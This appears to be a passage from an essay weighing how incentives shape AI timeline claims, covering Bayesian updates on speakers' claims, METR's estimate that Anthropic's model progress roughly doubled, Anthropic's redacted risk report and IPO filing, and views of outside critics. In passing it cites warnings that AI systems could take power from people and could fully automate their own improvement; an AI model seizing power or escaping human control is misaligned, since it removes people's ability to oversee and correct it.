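| What the reader learns | Chance if true | Chance if false | New probability, from 20% |
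|---|---|---|---|
| The company head makes the claim | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| The less interested speaker makes it | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| The company head declines to make it | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Someone who would always make it does so | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last row shows that if a company would say AI is near regardless of the facts, its saying so is no evidence either way. People often overreact by treating such a claim as evidence that AI is far away. The third row shows that a refusal can be more informative than a claim. Yngve, for example, had every reason to promise machine translation but would not give a date.

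If ten company heads made the first claim, their claims together might be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the heads compete for the same investors and read the same results. If the claims were independent, they would raise the probability to about 58%.

Nobody knows the right percentages for a real speaker. The table of forecasts suggests that Musk would often name an early date even when it was wrong. Most of the others' important deadlines have not passed yet.

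### When a company gains by claiming less

A company does not always want its AI to seem advanced, because rapid progress can alarm the public and regulators and trigger precautions the company has promised to take. Anthropic faced this pressure in August 2026, when it published a report on the risks of its models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative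 than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was literally true, and its belief that the estimate was probably too high partly excuses the wording. But a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

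This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic understated the acceleration, but weak evidence about why it did so. The company did discuss the subject publicly. In September, Amodei said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down.

### What METR could see

METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

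The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

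Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation, which is that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is almost exactly the excuse that Taylor distrusted in 2019. This time, however, outsiders had examined the secret evidence and could publish their conclusion, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe the kinds of evidence affected. But they reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different figure.

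METR's independence has varied between projects. It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR (2026) was also unpaid for a September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

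METR becomes more important if people think AI is advancing dangerously fast. It also needs AI companies to keep giving it access, which gives it a reason to be polite to them, but its record suggests that it still criticizes them. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the risk.

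The estimate does not translate directly into a date for human-level AI, because the speed may not stay doubled and the remaining problems may not be well specified. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

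### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under American law, a company is liable to buyers for materially false or misleading statements in such a filing, even if it did not mean to deceive them. This should make the filing more reliable than an interview, at least about facts. A company is harder to hold liable for a forecast, because an honest opinion that turns out wrong is not usually a false statement.

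Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and future commitments of $895.4 billion, which equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Anthropic therefore needs to grow a great deal, and it gains if investors expect its models to keep improving quickly.

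The revenue is also evidence that Claude is useful. Customers lose money if they pay for it and it does not work, so they have no reason to exaggerate its abilities. But a good coding assistant can save a company money whether or not human-level AI is near, just as Digital profited from XCON.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must weigh public benefit against profit and that its seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and played down the danger of its technology. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

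Investors heard both that self-improving AI was central to the business and that it was one of the risks. The warning is weak evidence that such AI is close, because lawyers advise companies to list every serious risk. A buyer who was warned has a weaker case if they later sue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in the filing.

Rijo reports that by 3 November Anthropic had amended the filing and added new text on AI safety. The same legal caution could explain the addition, so it is weak evidence that the company had learned something new.

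### What a staff survey could show

Private beliefs would be a better test of sincerity than public statements. Suppose an AI company surveyed its employees and the general public, and 80% of employees but 30% of the public expected human-level AI by 2030.

If the employees answered honestly, their chief executive would not be telling investors early dates that the staff privately rejected. But a company can choose whether to publish such a survey, employees gain if its shares rise, and people who doubt that AI will soon be powerful are less likely to work there. The staff would also know about unreleased models. Asking both groups what AI can already do would help. If they agreed, their disagreement would be about what comes next. Inside knowledge and wishful thinking would both have the most effect there, and the survey could not separate the two.

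### People with other interests

Some of the strongest warnings about AI come from people outside the companies. If money from investors were the main reason for early dates, people without that money should mostly name later ones. Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and he has warned that nobody knows how to keep such AI under control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, has warned for years that AI systems could take power from people.

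Christiano helped develop a way to train AI from human feedback at OpenAI and later founded the research center that METR grew out of. If people believe him, more money and talent will go to the safety research he has spent his career on. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. His warnings bring him attention, but they also tell people that his life's work may be a disaster. He had said in 2018 that AGI was far off, so he has changed his mind in public, which is hard for a famous scientist to do.

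Marcus has said since 2012 that he doubts today's methods will lead to human-level AI. He has written books and founded companies based on other approaches, and would look foolish if language models turned out to be enough. He also makes forecasts that others can check. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks he had helped choose, and Taylor scored him correct. One of her readers thought a late-2025 model could probably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, one of the tasks she had counted as unsolved.

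Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people and institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, even if capabilities improve quickly. As policy academics, they have a stake in this view, because if institutions matter most, governments need people who study them. Both have also built their reputations on criticizing AI hype. They disagree with the companies mainly about the effects of better models, so their view is hardly evidence that the companies exaggerate technical progress.

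Critics have accused safety groups of the same bias as companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers about human extinction as well as dates. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, whose backers care about that risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an alarmed point of view. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, saying that talk of extinction drew attention away from more urgent problems.

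Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask about extinction, and that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against expecting it. Her critics also have an interest in the dispute, since researchers who work on AI's present harms compete with safety groups for attention and grants. These interests don't show that the survey answers were wrong.

Safety funding can also favor late dates. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of having had bad AI timelines that controlled where money went and crowded out saner views. In 2020, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median date for AI that transforms the world at around 2050, which now looks late to many people. Safety researchers who wanted grants in those years had some reason to find that date plausible, just as engineers who want to work at Anthropic have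 some reason to believe in 2027.
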